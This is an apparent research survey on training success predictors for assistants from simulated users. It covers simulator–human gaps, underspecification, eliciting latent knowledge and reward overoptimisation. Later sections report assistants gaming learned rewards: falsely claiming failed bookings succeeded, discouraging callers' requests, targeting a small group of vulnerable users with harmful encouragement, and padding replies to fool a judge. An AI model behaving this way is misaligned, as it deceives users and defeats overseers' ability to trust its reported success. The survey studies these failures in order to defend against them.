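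Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) looked for missing behaviour on a larger scale in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described each user's behaviour, including how they made requests, responded to the assistant and gave background information. Mehri and colleagues then sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour and compared the share of real users in each cluster, P(c), with the share of simulated users, Q(c).

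One measure of the difference is Σ P(c) log(P(c)/Q(c)), where P(c) is how often people show behaviour c and Q(c) is how often simulators do. It is large when simulators rarely show behaviour that is common among people, which leaves the predictor with too few examples of that behaviour. Swapping P and Q gives a measure that is large when simulators often show behaviour that is rare among people. That wastes training data but doesn't leave the predictor without examples it needs. Most simulators did about as badly on both measures.

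A third measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, combines the two kinds of mismatch and is zero when the distributions are identical. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 0.246 on coding and 0.466 on writing, compared with 0.028 and 0.020 between two sets of real users with similar goals. On coding, Gemini reproduced people's requests for alternatives and their rejections of proposed solutions fairly well. It failed to reproduce their terse, businesslike messages and direct orders, and it added enthusiasm, thanks and farewells that people didn't use.

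A simple classifier distinguished real users from simulated ones with 90.9% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator. If the two groups are the same size, even 90.9% accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 2 × 0.909 − 1 ≈ 0.82, so the general bounds on transfer are again too loose to help. But the real users were talking to a different assistant, and some of the difference may be a response to that assistant's behavior.

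### Which goals people have

These studies gave simulated and real users the same goals, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the two groups want the same things. This is a sensible way to isolate differences in behaviour, but it removes differences in how common each goal is.

These studies also leave out users' unstated wishes, as the trials of trained assistants did. Seshadri and colleagues told participants not to make up information beyond their instructions. Mehri and colleagues, like Suh and colleagues before them, took users' goals from recorded conversations.

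Benchmark goals aren't meant to be typical, either. In one of Seshadri and colleagues' tasks, a customer who has just won the lottery wants to upgrade every item to the most expensive version. Such customers may be useful for testing an assistant, but a shop that trained a predictor on these tasks would get the wrong prior over customers' goals, which would affect predictions whenever the transcript left the goal uncertain.

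### What counts as success

Zhou and colleagues asked people in a survey whether the assistant had completed their task. People judged the assistant successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check. Of the conversations that passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful.

The check failed 180 conversations and passed 315, so these rates imply that its result differed from people's reports in about 231 of the 495, or 47%. People were no more likely to report success when the check passed a conversation than when it failed one. A predictor that reproduced the check perfectly would have differed from their reports just as often.

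The check and the participants disagree for several reasons, and the check isn't always wrong. Some participants said the task had failed because the company's policy didn't allow what they wanted. The check passed 81% of those conversations, which is correct if the assistant is supposed to refuse such requests. The check also fails an assistant whenever the outcome differs from the annotated one, even if the customer wouldn't mind the difference.

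Another cause is that participants, like the Cambridge group's paid testers, don't always follow their instructions. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, matched for difficulty. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user alone, and 40.0% of those with simulated users. Real customers aren't given instructions, so some of the disagreement should disappear outside the laboratory.

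People's own judgements aren't reliable labels either. Participants couldn't check the company's database, and they wouldn't have to live with a wrong refund.

Faults in the original tasks, some of which Sierra corrected in 2026, may also explain some of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues note that known faults could affect their absolute figures, though they compared people and simulators on the same tasks. It is unknown how much of the 47% would remain with the corrected tasks.

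Labels have a different bias when the simulated user supplies the rating. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant higher than people did on seeming human and on whether it would use the assistant again, but was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) gives examples of simulated users accepting work by looser standards than the real user had applied.

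### Why better assistants don't make better simulated users

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that better AI assistants were worse at simulating users. Developers train assistants to be helpful and thorough, but people often put only partial effort into a message and refine their request as they go.

Naous and colleagues trained models to play the user. When one of these models replaced an assistant prompted to play the user, GPT-4o's success rate on coding and mathematics fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. They interpret the drop as evidence that GPT-4o struggles with more realistic users.

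A lower success rate can also result from a simulated user garbling its task. Zhou and colleagues found that UserLM-8b, an 8-billion-parameter simulator from Naous and colleagues, used 4.8 identifiers such as order numbers per turn, compared with 2.6 for people. It sometimes opened the conversation as if it were the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low success rates with specialised simulators to the simulators' difficulty following complicated instructions. If so, the computed labels would record failures that real customers wouldn't have had.

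Other evidence supports the weaker claim that general ability isn't enough:

- On Zhou and colleagues' index, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. In the GPT family the newer model did better, with 73.5 for GPT-5.1 and 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo.
- *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) found that GPT-5 and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model were little more human-like than an untrained 8-billion-parameter one. Rewarding the small model for being hard to tell from a person did help.
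- In a preliminary test on writing, Mehri and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was closer to real users before its assistant training than after it.

The ranking of simulators also depends on the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked near the bottom of the proprietary models in Zhou and colleagues' test but was the closest of all 24 simulators to real users in Mehri and colleagues' coding conversations. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to simulate people, came last on the first test and almost tied with Gemini on the second. A likely reason is that τ-bench customers must keep track of exact names, orders and conditions, while the WildChat goals are looser descriptions of what someone wanted.

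### Attempts to narrow the gap

Telling a model to act more like a person has mixed effects. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. Its share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But its share of uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

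Seshadri and colleagues tried a smaller change, limiting the simulated user to one or two polite expressions per conversation. This reduced the calibration error for speakers of African American Vernacular English by 4.9 points and raised it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4. Both effects are small enough to be partly noise. Of the 18 tasks, 11 moved to a different difficulty level, but with five runs per task, we would expect about seven or eight to move by chance.

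Mixing simulators helps when they behave differently from each other. Mehri and colleagues chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation, which lowered the divergence from real users on coding from 0.246 to 0.226. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to a Gemma model it resembled did worse than using Gemma alone. Many simulators resemble each other, so training on several may add little coverage.

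Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) had more success in *SimulatorArena* by describing individual users in detail. Their collection has 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants. The researchers had GPT-4o play each person, using a profile of that person's knowledge or preferences, writing habits and ways of interacting. A language model rated the assistants in the simulated conversations.

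The profiles raised the correlation between these ratings and people's own from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. Dou and colleagues say the simulated evaluation costs less than 3% as much as one with people. But the profiles came from the same conversations the simulator was imitating, so the result doesn't show how well the method would represent people whose conversations the developer doesn't have.

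*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* later compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, including one built with Dou and colleagues' method. That simulator was the best at ordering nine assistants by real users' satisfaction. It put 30 of the 36 pairs of assistants in the right order, a rank agreement of 0.67. A simulator developed for the paper, built on Claude Sonnet 5, matched the overall behaviour of real users better but ordered only 26 pairs correctly. Phan and colleagues' simulator, which had done well on Zhou and colleagues' index, came last overall.

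Resembling people and judging assistants correctly thus seem to be partly separate abilities. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) found the same for simulated users of search engines. How hard it was for a classifier to tell a simulator from real users had almost no correlation (0.09) with whether the simulator ranked search systems correctly. The difference between simulated and real users in how far down the results they clicked had a stronger correlation with correct ranking (0.43 in absolute value).

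Ranking assistants is also easier than judging single conversations. Dou and colleagues calculated their correlations from 27 group averages per task, such as one assistant's average rating on problems of one difficulty. Averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals. Among pairs of people who used the same assistant for the same document topic, 42% gave ratings more than one point apart on a ten-point scale. A success predictor has to score individual conversations, and for those in this collection, the simulators trained to rate the assistant reached a correlation of only about 0.40.

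## Which rule does the predictor learn when several fit the simulated labels?

The computed labels record which simulated conversations succeeded, but not why, so the network could learn any rule that matches the labels on those conversations. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These predictors can behave very differently on data from other sources.

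Every predictor that fits the simulated labels is wrong in the same way about the caller who never mentions the food. Underspecification is a different problem, in which a good predictor may be among those that fit, but nothing in the training procedure favors it. D'Amour and colleagues retrained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The retrained models did equally well on ordinary held-out tests, but in every application their results differed on tests designed to probe what they had learned.

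### Two rules for the restaurant predictor

Consider two rules that the restaurant predictor could have learned:

- Rule A: the assistant supplied everything the user requested.
- Rule B: the conversation ended before the 30-turn limit.

Rule A is the function q that Su and colleagues wanted the network to learn. Rule B is much simpler, because it uses only the number of the last turn. Most simulated failures ran to the turn limit, so the two rules give nearly the same results in simulation. They give different results when people give up early. The counts below are invented to show the effect.

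| | 1,000 simulated callers | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Received everything they requested | 500 | 800 |
| Gave up early with a request unmet | 10 | 150 |
| Reached the turn limit | 490 | 50 |
| Success rate according to rule A | 50% | 80% |
| Success rate according to rule B | 51% | 95% |
| Agreement between the rules | 99% | 85% |

Among the real users, rule B labels 150 of the 200 failures as successes. Its F-measure would still be 0.91, close to the 0.93 that Su and colleagues reported in simulation, because the F-measure doesn't count correctly identified failures and most of these calls succeed.

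A developer can't tell from held-out accuracy in simulation which rule the network learned. The accuracies of two rules can differ by at most the share of conversations on which they disagree, which is 1% here. Su and colleagues' predictor mislabelled about 6% of the mixed test set, so the developer couldn't distinguish a one-point difference from errors with other causes. A larger test set would measure the accuracy more precisely, but the developer still wouldn't know what produced the 94%. If every simulated failure ran to the limit, the rules would agree on every simulated conversation, and no amount of simulated data could distinguish them.

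Su and colleagues didn't test which rule their network had learned, but they trained another network to compress and reconstruct whole conversations without success labels. Length was one of the most prominent features of the compressed versions, for both simulated and human conversations. So networks pick up length easily, but the finding doesn't show how much the success predictor relied on it.

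### Tests that separate the rules

A useful test needs conversations for which the rules give different predictions. Su and colleagues' mixed test set varied the rate of speech errors, which gave simulated callers little new reason to hang up, so a predictor that had learned either rule could have passed it.

The developer can construct such conversations by editing simulated ones. In a conversation that succeeded in six turns, the developer keeps the user's request for the phone number and the goodbye, but replaces the assistant's answer with an irrelevant remark. Rule A now gives failure and rule B still gives success. The developer can also pad a successful conversation with small talk until it reaches the limit, so that only rule A gives success. D'Amour and colleagues call such tests contrastive evaluations. The developer knows the right answers without knowing any real caller's goal,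 but the tests can detect only wrong rules that someone has thought of.

A second simulator can produce many conversations on which the rules disagree. If simulated callers hang up with a probability of 3% at each turn, about 17% of them leave during a six-turn conversation, and the program still has their goals. Adding these conversations to the training data as well as the test data would stop rule B from fitting the labels. But random hang-ups differ from those of people who leave because the assistant contradicted itself, so another wrong rule might fit the new labels.

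The original simulator may also be enough if it produces some exceptions and the developer examines them separately. In the invented example, 100,000 simulated conversations would include about 1,000 early failures. Rule B would get all of them wrong, but these errors would lower its overall accuracy by only about one percentage point.

The most direct test is an audit of human conversations. Of the 950 calls that rule B labels successful, 150 (about 16%) are failures. An auditor who checks 30 of these calls at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, and could estimate the failure rate to within 5 percentage points by checking about 200. The auditor can apply rule A by reading the transcript, but has to ask the callers whether they had wishes they never mentioned.

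A developer can also train several predictors with different random seeds and run them all on the same unlabelled human conversations. If the predictors often disagree, the simulated labels haven't determined the rule. Agreement is less informative, since every predictor may have learned rule B.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, has a general version of this problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that operates a building to protect a diamond, using plans too complicated for people to follow. The system includes a model that predicts what the building's camera will show. If a plan involves tampering with the camera, the model has to represent the tampering somehow to predict the picture, but people watching the video see only a safe diamond.

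The developers therefore train a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They use situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, and hope that the reporter will also answer honestly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The direct translator converts the model's own estimate of what happened into terms that people use.
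- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the planned actions.

If people label the simple situations correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers on all of them, so the labels don't favor either. If people make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

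Christiano and colleagues think such training could plausibly produce an honest reporter, but they reject the method because they can also construct a plausible case in which it fails, and they want a method for which they can't. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into a theorem. They define an honest agent as one that reports its own beliefs, and prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce one, even if all the feedback is correct. An agent that simulates the evaluation can earn as much reward as an honest one. The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't estimate how often training would fail.

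The success predictor has the same problem, because its training labels are correct but fit more than one rule. It might learn to predict whether the caller would believe the call had succeeded, which would make it a counterpart to the human simulator. That belief matches the computed label in most cases, but not when the caller receives a wrong phone number and has no way of knowing it is wrong.

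The problems differ in who knows the missing fact. Christiano and colleagues assume that the model knows about the tampering, but when a caller wants Indian food and never says so, only the caller knows. Friedl and colleagues make a related distinction between facts hidden from the people asking the questions and facts hidden from the AI, and a caller's unstated wish is hidden from both.

This affects which remedies could work. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations usually still recovered the right answer. A similar classifier might detect that an assistant refunded the wrong card if the assistant has a record of it, but it couldn't detect a wish the customer never expressed. However, a developer can ask some customers what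 they wanted, while Christiano and colleagues consider situations in which no person can give a reliable answer.

### Evaluators trained on easier problems

Researchers can measure how well an evaluator works without labels by taking a task with known answers and hiding some of them during training. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this with MATH, a set of competition problems rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. They trained reward models on solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3, then used them to score solutions at levels 4 and 5.

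One experiment used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on the reward model's scores for each step of a solution. The table shows the percentage of test problems it solved. The two starting models had learned from different sets of worked solutions to easy problems.

| Training | Start 1: easy | Start 1: hard | Start 2: easy | Start 2: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 28.2 | 12.2 | 44.1 | 14.9 |
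| Easy problems, answers checked | 42.0 | 14.1 | 50.8 | 15.3 |
| All problems, reward model added | 45.4 | 14.9 | 53.8 | 16.0 |

The best model solved 34.0% of all the problems, compared with 33.0% for the previous best, which had learned from labels at every level. Most of the improvement came on easy problems. The score on hard problems rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, which amounts to three more solutions, since the percentages imply that the test had about 262 hard problems. With a different training algorithm, iterative DPO, using the reward model on hard problems reduced the score on those problems to 10.7%.

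A model may fail to improve because it can't solve hard problems, even if the reward model judges solutions well. Sun and colleagues separated the two abilities in a programming test, where a reward model trained on introductory problems chose the best of 16 programs for each harder problem. With 34-billion-parameter models, this raised the number of interview-level problems solved from 10 out of 300 with a single program to 32. That is much better evidence that a reward model can remain useful beyond its training labels.

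Later work found less transfer between levels of difficulty. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ranked the questions in six datasets by how thousands of language models had answered them, and divided each dataset into ten levels. Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time. The gains were largest at neighbouring levels, and when the training and test levels were far apart, the fine-tuned models sometimes did worse than the originals. Human measures of difficulty mostly correlated weakly with these rankings, so Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies, including the one by Sun and colleagues, may have overestimated the transfer.

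However, their experiment tested models that answer questions, while Sun and colleagues' main claim was that evaluators transfer better than models that produce answers. For both kinds of model, correctness means the same thing on easy and hard problems, but a success predictor also has to work for users who behave differently from the simulated ones.

### Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

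Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied labels that contain errors. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on the results. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The supervisor is the small model, the student is the large model trained on the small model's labels, and the ceiling is the large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 70% and the ceiling's is 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5.

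On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median recovery was about 25%, but it rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers. Reward models that predict which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

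Burns and colleagues suggest that a model may already have learned the task in pretraining, so the labels only have to elicit that ability. This is a reason for optimism about predictors built on language models, which have presumably learned from their training text what it means to answer a request. The Cambridge network had no such training, so it had to learn what counts as success entirely from simulated conversations.

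Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. But in early experiments, students generalised worse when the errors were easy to imitate, and a rule that depends only on the turn number is very easy to imitate. The students may also have had little practice at imitating small models during training, whereas future systems may be very good at imitating people.

A theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), likewise traces the student's main limitations to its supervisor and its training objective, and warns against training for too long on weak labels. This matters for a success predictor when the computed labels are wrong, as some of τ-bench's are. Even with perfect labels, the predictor could learn rule B.

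### Good accuracy from the wrong rule

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, found the clearest case of a reward model that transfers well without having learned the intended rule. They tested reward models on 69 changes between training and test data, always asking them to pick the response that follows the instruction better. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on Python problems picked correctly on 84% of US history questions, where guessing would give 50%. It had not learned to recognise instruction-following, although that accuracy looks like strong evidence that it had.

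On constructed examples, however, the model trained on general instructions and exam questions preferred disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. It also favoured common human misconceptions. Across all the tests, it picked the correct response 66% of the time, but it picked the response to which the original language model assigned a higher probability 70% of the time.

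Clymer and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to favour responses typical of internet text, because such responses usually follow instructions. Larger models did better on unfamiliar subjects but, on average, no better on the examples designed to expose a wrong rule. The best of seven training methods was close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 hardest tests.

A success predictor could pass the same kind of misleading test. If failed hotel calls ran to the turn limit, as failed restaurant calls did, rule B would transfer from restaurants to hotels as well as rule A. High accuracy on hotel bookings would then not show which rule the predictor had learned.

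### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Researchers have recently studied whether training language models with rewards from tasks with checkable answers also improves answers that no program can check. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 questions at a time. They varied the kind of question and whether the reward came from a check against the correct answer or from a reward model trained on human preferences. The table gives accuracy on mathematics and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses to open-ended requests with those of a reference model.

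| Training questions | Reward | Mathematics | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Checked answer | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% |
| Many academic subjects | Checked answer | 77.6% | 35.1% |
| Many academic subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics with checked answers raised the win rate on open-ended requests by about 26 points. Training on chat with the reward model raised it by 57 points and was almost as good for mathematics as training on mathematics. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, still reached a win rate of only 30.3%. Yin and colleagues conclude that checking answers doesn't reward the qualities that matter in open-ended conversation.

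These results concern transfer in the trained assistant, not in a reward model such as the Cambridge predictor. *J1* (2025) offers a suitable test for reward models. It trains a judge on 22,000 synthetic pairs of responses, then tests it on 10,200 pairs that people ranked and 12,700 pairs from benchmarks with checkable answers. A judge that did well only on the checkable pairs would have learned a rule that doesn't extend to people's preferences.

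Other researchers avoid relying on this transfer. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions so that a program can check the answers, on the grounds that reward models are less reliable. *S2J* (2025) trains its judge on pairs built from questions with checkable answers but, for subjective tasks, adds pairs that several people ranked consistently. The equivalent for a success predictor would be to train on simulated conversations and a smaller number judged by real users.

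## What happens when an assistant is trained to score well on the predictor?

An inaccurate predictor can still train a good assistant. If its mistakes are equally common whatever the assistant does, they shrink the reward for success but hardly change which behaviour earns the most.

### When the errors are harmless

Suppose the predictor passes a share e_fp of failed conversations and fails a share e_fn of successful ones, for every assistant alike. An assistant with true success rate p then has an expected reward for success of

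20 × [(1 − e_fn) × p + e_fp × (1 − p)] = 20 × [e_fp + (1 − e_fp − e_fn) × p]

As long as the two error rates add up to less than 1, the expected reward rises with the success rate p, so it ranks assistants in the same order as their success rates. Su and colleagues reported label accuracy above 93% in simulation. If both error rates are 7%, the expected reward is 1.4 + 17.2p, so each additional success adds 17.2 points on average instead of 20.

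Each turn still lowers the score by one point, which slightly favours speed. An extra question is worth asking if it raises the success rate by more than 5 percentage points, but the predictor rewards it only if the increase is more than 5.8. An assistant would therefore learn to skip a question that adds 5.5 percentage points, which would lower its true score by 0.1 points per conversation.

Errors of this kind also slow learning. To tell apart two assistants that each succeed about half the time, a developer needs 1.35 times as many conversations (1/0.86²) as with perfect labels. With error rates of 30%, the factor is 6.25 (1/0.4²). This fits the Cambridge group's finding that wrong rewards in 30% of conversations badly harmed learning. It may also explain why an imperfect predictor could train a good restaurant assistant in a few hundred calls.

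### When the assistant influences the errors

A learned predictor tends to consistently misjudge certain kinds of transcript, and an assistant trained to score well on it can learn to produce more of them.

A predictor that is about 93% accurate makes about 70 errors on 1,000 simulated conversations. If half of the conversations are successful and the errors are evenly split between successes and failures, the predictor labels about 35 failures as successes. An assistant that produced only conversations like those 35 would have a predicted success rate of 100% and a true success rate of zero. The 93% figure doesn't measure how easily training would lead an assistant to produce such conversations.

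A new policy leaves the goal posterior unchanged, but it can produce transcripts that don't appear in the predictor's data, and the predictor has to extrapolate to score them.

### An assistant that discourages requests

Suppose 100 callers want a cheap restaurant in the north and its phone number, and 40 of them also want the address. One assistant gives the number and waits. The 40 ask for the address and get it, which takes an extra turn. A second assistant gives the number and adds that the restaurant will be happy to answer any other questions. Callers take this as a cue to end the call and say goodbye without asking for the address.

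| | Waits for requests | Discourages requests |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns | 3.4 | 3 |
| Predicted success rate | 100% | 100% |
| True success rate | 100% | 60% |
| Predicted return | 16.6 | 17 |
| True return | 16.6 | 9 |

The numbers are invented, but the predictor in this example has learned exactly the rule that Su and colleagues wanted, which is whether the assistant supplied everything the caller requested. The second assistant satisfies that rule by discouraging callers from making requests. This strategy gains more when the assistant might get requests wrong. If the first assistant gets one address in ten wrong, its predicted return drops to 15.8, and the second assistant's lead grows from 0.4 points to 1.2.

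The agenda-based simulated caller wouldn't expose the problem, because it would ignore the hint and ask for the address anyway. As with the caller who never mentions food, the correct prediction for the same transcript is lower for people (0.6) than in simulation (1).

### What a low error rate guarantees

Fluri, Lang and colleagues studied the general problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They assume that a developer knows a reward model's average error on some distribution of training data. If that distribution covers every situation and the error is low enough, optimising against the model gives a policy close to the best one. The rarer some situations are in the data, the lower the error has to be. For any error above zero, however small, there are data distributions on which a model can have an average error that low and still give its highest score to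 a bad policy.

If a bad policy's conversations make up less than 1% of the training data, a predictor can give every one of them a perfect score and still have an average error below 1%, provided it is right about everything else. Fluri and colleagues show that similar failures remain possible with regularisation, which penalises departures from the initial policy during training.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, worked out what regularisation does provide. They assume that the predicted and true rewards have a correlation r over the behaviour of an initial policy, and that the new policy does nothing the initial one never did. Then

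true gain ≥ (1/r) × [predicted gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is in standard deviations of the reward under the initial policy. χ² is the average squared importance weight minus 1, with the initial policy as the source and the new policy as the target. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed.

The predictor with 35 false passes in 1,000 conversations has an r of 0.86. Suppose training makes predicted successes 1.5 times as common and predicted failures half as common, without changing the mix within either group. The predicted success rate rises from 50% to 75%, χ² is 0.25, and the bound guarantees a true improvement of at least 14 percentage points. If the assistant instead produces only the 35 false passes, each becomes about 29 times as common, χ² is nearly 28, and the bound allows any outcome, including total failure.

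### Reward overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised assistants to score well on the smaller models, and tracked both those scores and the gold reward.

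The small model's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues related the gold reward to d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the assistant's behaviour has moved from where it started:

- Choosing the best of n responses: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. Both vary with the method and the reward model. Training the reward model on more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. A larger assistant started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller assistant's.

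Training an assistant directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, also leads to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Penalising long answers didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how far an assistant can safely move from its starting model, given the amount of data behind the reward model. With M comparisons and a KL divergence from the starting model of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), so K should grow with log M. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model to supply the gold reward and varied M from 600 to 300,000. That increase about doubles log M, which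 by the formula raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

In these experiments, the same model labels the training data and grades the result. A success predictor's labels come from simulated users, but the assistant serves real ones, so the true success rate with real users could start falling earlier than the formulas suggest, however much simulated data the developer collects.

### Which mistakes does training find first?

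Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a developer can predict before training which flaw in a judge a model will exploit first. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a language model judging its answers against the correct ones. For each known flaw in a judge, they multiplied how often the model produced the kind of bad answer that exploits it before training by how often the judge accepted such answers. In all 12 of the main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it first exploited the flaw with the highest product.

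A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to whether a model would learn to exploit it. Lyu and colleagues measured balanced accuracies of 93 to 99% for the judges, yet models still learned to exploit some of them. Of two closely related judges, the more accurate one failed in all three runs on hard problems, while the less accurate one failed in one. Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where the model seldom earned reward legitimately.

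Lyu and colleagues had deliberately taught the model to produce the bad answers sometimes, and they put no limit on how far it could drift. But the same calculation is possible for a success predictor. Suppose an assistant discourages requests in 2% of conversations, and the predictor wrongly passes 40% of those. It also forgets the phone number in 10% of conversations, and the predictor passes 1% of those. The predictor therefore passes discouragement in 0.8% of all conversations and forgetting in 0.1%, so discouragement is the more likely exploit, even though forgetting is more common. The developer can use transcripts alone to measure how often the assistant discourages callers, but measuring the predictor's error rate requires asking some callers what they wanted.

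### Training on simulated users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that an assistant can learn to influence the users who supply its reward. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that its developer had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the assistant on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones with the updated assistant, and repeated the process. The settings included emotional support, travel bookings, advice on risky decisions and political questions.

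Harmful behaviour emerged in every setting, often within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the tool returned an error that users couldn't see, and they gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead questioned whether the trip was a good idea, much as the hypothetical restaurant assistant discourages callers from asking for more.

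In the emotional-support setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise them from details of their background and encourage them, while behaving well with almost everyone else. Encouraging everyone would have lost reward with the other 98%, so the assistant scored higher by treating the two groups differently. A success predictor creates the same incentive if it overrates conversations with a group of callers that the assistant can recognise.

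Two remedies had mixed results:

- Adding standard safety examples to every round reduced the harm only slightly, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. It did improve scores on safety benchmarks, which could give a developer false confidence.
- Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the false claims, but the assistant switched to talking users out of booking, which the filter often missed.

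No real people took part in these experiments, and the susceptible users rewarded harmful replies because their prompts made them do so. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic. They reply that only a small minority of real users has to behave this way for the problem to arise, and that repeatedly deploying such an assistant to people would be costly and possibly unethical. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators. The 2% experiment is good evidence that training can find such a minority if it exists, but it doesn't show how many real users would reward the same behaviour.

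The reward in these experiments was also a user's rating rather than a computed label. A program that checked for a booking would have caught the false claims, and so could a success predictor that sees the tool's error message. The case of the user who decides not to travel is harder to judge, because people change their minds. A predictor trained on simulated users who sometimes revise their goals might reasonably count that conversation as a success.

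### Exploiting the simulated user

An assistant can find ways to exploit a simulated user even when the labels are perfect. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained customer-service agents with a reward based on whether the database ended in the correct state, so there was no learned predictor to exploit. It compared two versions of the simulated customer, one that gave nearly the same reply every time and one with more random variation. Agents trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards in training but did worse on τ²-bench. The paper suggests that agents can learn phrasing that gets extra hints from a particular simulator. Its test customers were also simulated, so the drop in performance with real customers could be larger or smaller.

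*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained a model to write a person's side of a conversation, with a 3-billion-parameter model as the judge. The trained model learned to exploit the judge by writing at great length, repeating earlier details and offering several alternative replies in brackets. Attempts to fix these problems one at a time, with filters and a reward based on length, stopped some of them but led to new exploits. All of the exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was too expensive to use in training.

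### Limiting how far the assistant can move

The usual defence is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the initial policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early, although they warn that the result may depend on their settings. A penalty can therefore prevent the gold reward from declining without improving the reward model.

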